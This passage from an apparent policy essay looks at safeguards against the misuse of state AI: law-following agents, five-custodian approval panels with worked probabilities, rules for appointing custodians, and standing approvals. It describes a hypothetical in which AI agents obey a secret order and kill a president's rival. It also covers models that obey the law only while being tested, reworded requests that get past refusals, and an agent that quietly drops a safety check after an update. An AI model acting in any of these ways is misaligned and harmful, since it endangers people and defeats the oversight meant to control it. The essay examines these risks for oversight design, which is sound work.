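| Sharing advanced AI with Congress, auditors and other agencies | Both | More people could leak or misuse it, and rival bodies can provoke the resentment seen with counterbalancing |

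As Forethought concedes, a leader who planned to seize power could first remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that removing some of them requires another party's consent. For example, a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports this, since the department could not rewrite the company's terms but could exclude the company and turn to other suppliers.

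Forethought also thinks many leaders may be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not set out to dismantle safeguards. If so, even removable safeguards would prevent some coups.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose building a check into the system itself. They argue that AI agents, which they define as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

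In a hypothetical military example set in 2032, a president facing re-election sends a secret order through an AI adviser that can transmit commands directly to the forces. The direct line exists to keep the president in control if she cannot reach the secretary of defense. A team of AI agents then hacks her rival's self-driving campaign bus and steers it off a bridge. The order went to AI agents rather than to soldiers, who would have had a duty to refuse it.

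The threat of punishment does little to prevent such abuses. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars, explains that officials often have legal immunity and may hope for pardons, and that public funds usually pay any damages. Few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents even less than it deters human officials.

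O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that the government test AI agents before giving them powerful roles and accept only those that reach a minimum score. They also suggest chips that would run only certified agents, much as an iPhone runs only the apps Apple allows. Congress could require the government's AI agents to run on such chips.

Law-following AI mainly guards against unlawful obedience, though it would also refuse illegal orders from the general. Because legislatures make the law, law-following AI has a better democratic basis than a model trained on a company's own values. That partly answers the objection that a private company should not dictate to an elected government.

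But in the general's case the law is in doubt. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent relying on its own legal reasoning might reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions and threaten the legal order by acting on them. The machine would then be defying lawful authority. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide. If it predicted a 55 percent chance that a court would uphold the president's order, someone would need to have decided beforehand whether that was high enough for the agent to obey.

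They also leave open which laws an agent must follow. They consider obeying the Constitution and the law against murder far more important than obeying jaywalking rules, and they accept that requiring obedience to every law may be too burdensome.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that developers can guarantee lawful behaviour in advance. A model might recognise that it is being tested and obey the law only during the test, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". A model that follows only the letter of the law may also find a technically legal way to defeat the law's purpose. To follow the spirit of the law, it would need the kind of moral judgement that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. Hernandez Delgado therefore wants monitoring and limits on capabilities to continue after deployment. Experiments on model refusal support this view,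 since rewording a request often got past the models' objections.

### Approval by five custodians

A panel's voting rule affects both how often it approves improper requests and how often it blocks proper ones. Suppose each custodian independently approves 10 percent of improper requests and 95 percent of proper ones. These numbers are invented, so results based on them do not predict how real custodians would behave.

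| Rule | Improper requests approved | Proper requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 95% |
| Any three of five | about 0.9% | about 99.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | about 77% |

There are ten ways to choose three custodians from five, so the chance that exactly three approve an improper request is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent. The chance that four or five approve adds about 0.05 percent. The three-of-five rule approves fewer improper requests and blocks fewer proper ones than a single custodian would, because one person's mistake no longer decides the outcome. Requiring all five to approve almost eliminates improper approvals but blocks nearly a quarter of proper requests.

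These results depend on the custodians being independent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that one leader has appointed loyalists who approve anything as all five custodians. Under the three-of-five rule, the risk of approving an improper request becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 percent, nearly seven times the 0.86 percent risk with independent custodians.

Requiring all five to approve would lower this risk only to about 5 percent, and the panel would block more than a fifth of proper requests. Under the three-of-five rule, halving the chance of a packed panel would lower the risk to 3.3 percent without blocking more proper requests.

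A leader can gain control without appointing the whole panel. With one loyalist in place, two of the other four custodians must also approve, and the risk is 5.2 percent. It rises to 27 percent with two loyalists and 100 percent with three. Three custodians who refused everything would also block every lawful order.

### Appointment and removal

The rules for appointing and removing custodians matter more than the number of keys. If the president could dismiss custodians at will, he could replace them until three of the five agreed with him. The threat of dismissal might be enough to make them comply. If he appointed all five in the same year, they might share his views even if none had promised him anything.

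Congress could require that different bodies choose the custodians and that the custodians' terms be staggered, so that no leader could quickly fill three places. It could also bar acting appointments and keep the requirement at three approvals even when posts are vacant. Otherwise a president might leave posts vacant until one or two loyalists made up a majority. Forethought suggests that the legislature might have to approve appointments and removals for top positions in a centralised AI project.

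The US Congress would have difficulty limiting the president's power to dismiss the custodians. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the president could dismiss certain postmasters. A president would probably cite that case if Congress tried to protect the custodians in the same way. Senate confirmation would offer less protection if the president's party controlled the Senate.

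### The president's claim to command

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the president, as commander in chief, can give orders directly to the armed forces. A panel that could block his lawful orders would arguably take away some of the powers of his office. Another objection is democratic, since voters chose the president but not the custodians.

This objection is weaker against law-following AI than against a panel. Soldiers must already disobey clearly unlawful orders, so a model that refused the same orders would not take any lawful power from the president. This argument does not cover a model that mistakenly refuses a lawful order.

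The duty to disobey applies even if the president cannot be prosecuted. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a president has absolute immunity for acts within his exclusive constitutional authority. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that this immunity could protect a president who ordered a political assassination. Other lawyers strongly dispute her reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a president might rely on it anyway.

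Supporters of a panel would have to rely mainly on Congress's powers to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. For example, Congress might refuse to pay for a decisive AI that could run without the custodians' approval. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a weaker precedent than it may seem because it gave the civilian custodians no veto.

A panel with narrower power would be easier to defend. It might judge only whether an order was lawful, and the president could override a refusal after informing Congress and waiting a day. This would give Congress and the courts some time to respond, much as the Atomic Energy Commission gave Kennedy time to review Eisenhower's last transfer order. The delay would not stop a president willing to wait, and a day would be too long during an attack.

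### Delay and theft

Even a willing panel takes time to reach. If each custodian has a 90 percent chance of answering within ten minutes, at least three of the five would answer in time about 99 percent of the time, but all five would do so only 59 percent of the time. These figures are invented and assume that the custodians' communications fail independently, but an enemy might cut off all five at once. An attack by another state's AI might also be over in less than ten minutes.

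O'Keefe and colleagues expect governments to feel pressure to adopt AI agents if foreign competitors do. A law-following model would suit such a government better than a panel, because the model could check an order without waiting for anyone. Approving some defensive actions in advance would also save time.

Dividing custody could also make theft more likely. If five bodies each kept a full copy of the weights, and each copy had an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be almost 10 percent.

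The government could reduce the risk of theft by keeping one copy of the weights in one guarded place and dividing only the power to approve uses. This would not help if the government used several suppliers, because each would have its own model to guard. Congress would have to decide whether it worried more about a secret loyalty in a single supplier's model or about theft from one of several suppliers.

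### Approving classes of use

Custodians could not examine every request to a system in constant use. If the command made 1,000 requests a day and each took five minutes to read, every custodian would have 83 hours of reading a day. They would either approve requests unread or hand the job to another AI system.

The custodians could instead approve classes of use. Defensive work such as removing malware could have standing permission, as suggested earlier. Entering a foreign network might need three approvals, and cutting communications inside the United States might need those approvals and a court's consent. This would give the custodians time to study the few requests that could do the most damage.

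This approach fails if someone can classify a dangerous request as harmless. The president's staff might describe the shutdown of a state's telephone network as an emergency repair. Auditors could compare the description with what the system did, but they might find the mismatch only after the shutdown.

A standing approval can also outlast the safeguards that justified it. In *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus*, Wee describes a business whose AI agent may place orders of up to £50,000 with approved suppliers. At first the agent checks a live register before each order, but after an update it uses stored records. Months later it places a £40,000 order with a supplier that the business has removed from the register. The agent still has the same account and spending limit, but it no longer performs the check that made the limit safe.

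Wee argues that an approval for important uses should state which changes to the system require a new decision. The general's command, for example, could lose its permission to remove malware if anyone retrained the model, connected it to civilian networks or cut the staff below a set number. Someone outside the command would have to notice the change and be willing to suspend a system that the country might by then depend on for its defence.
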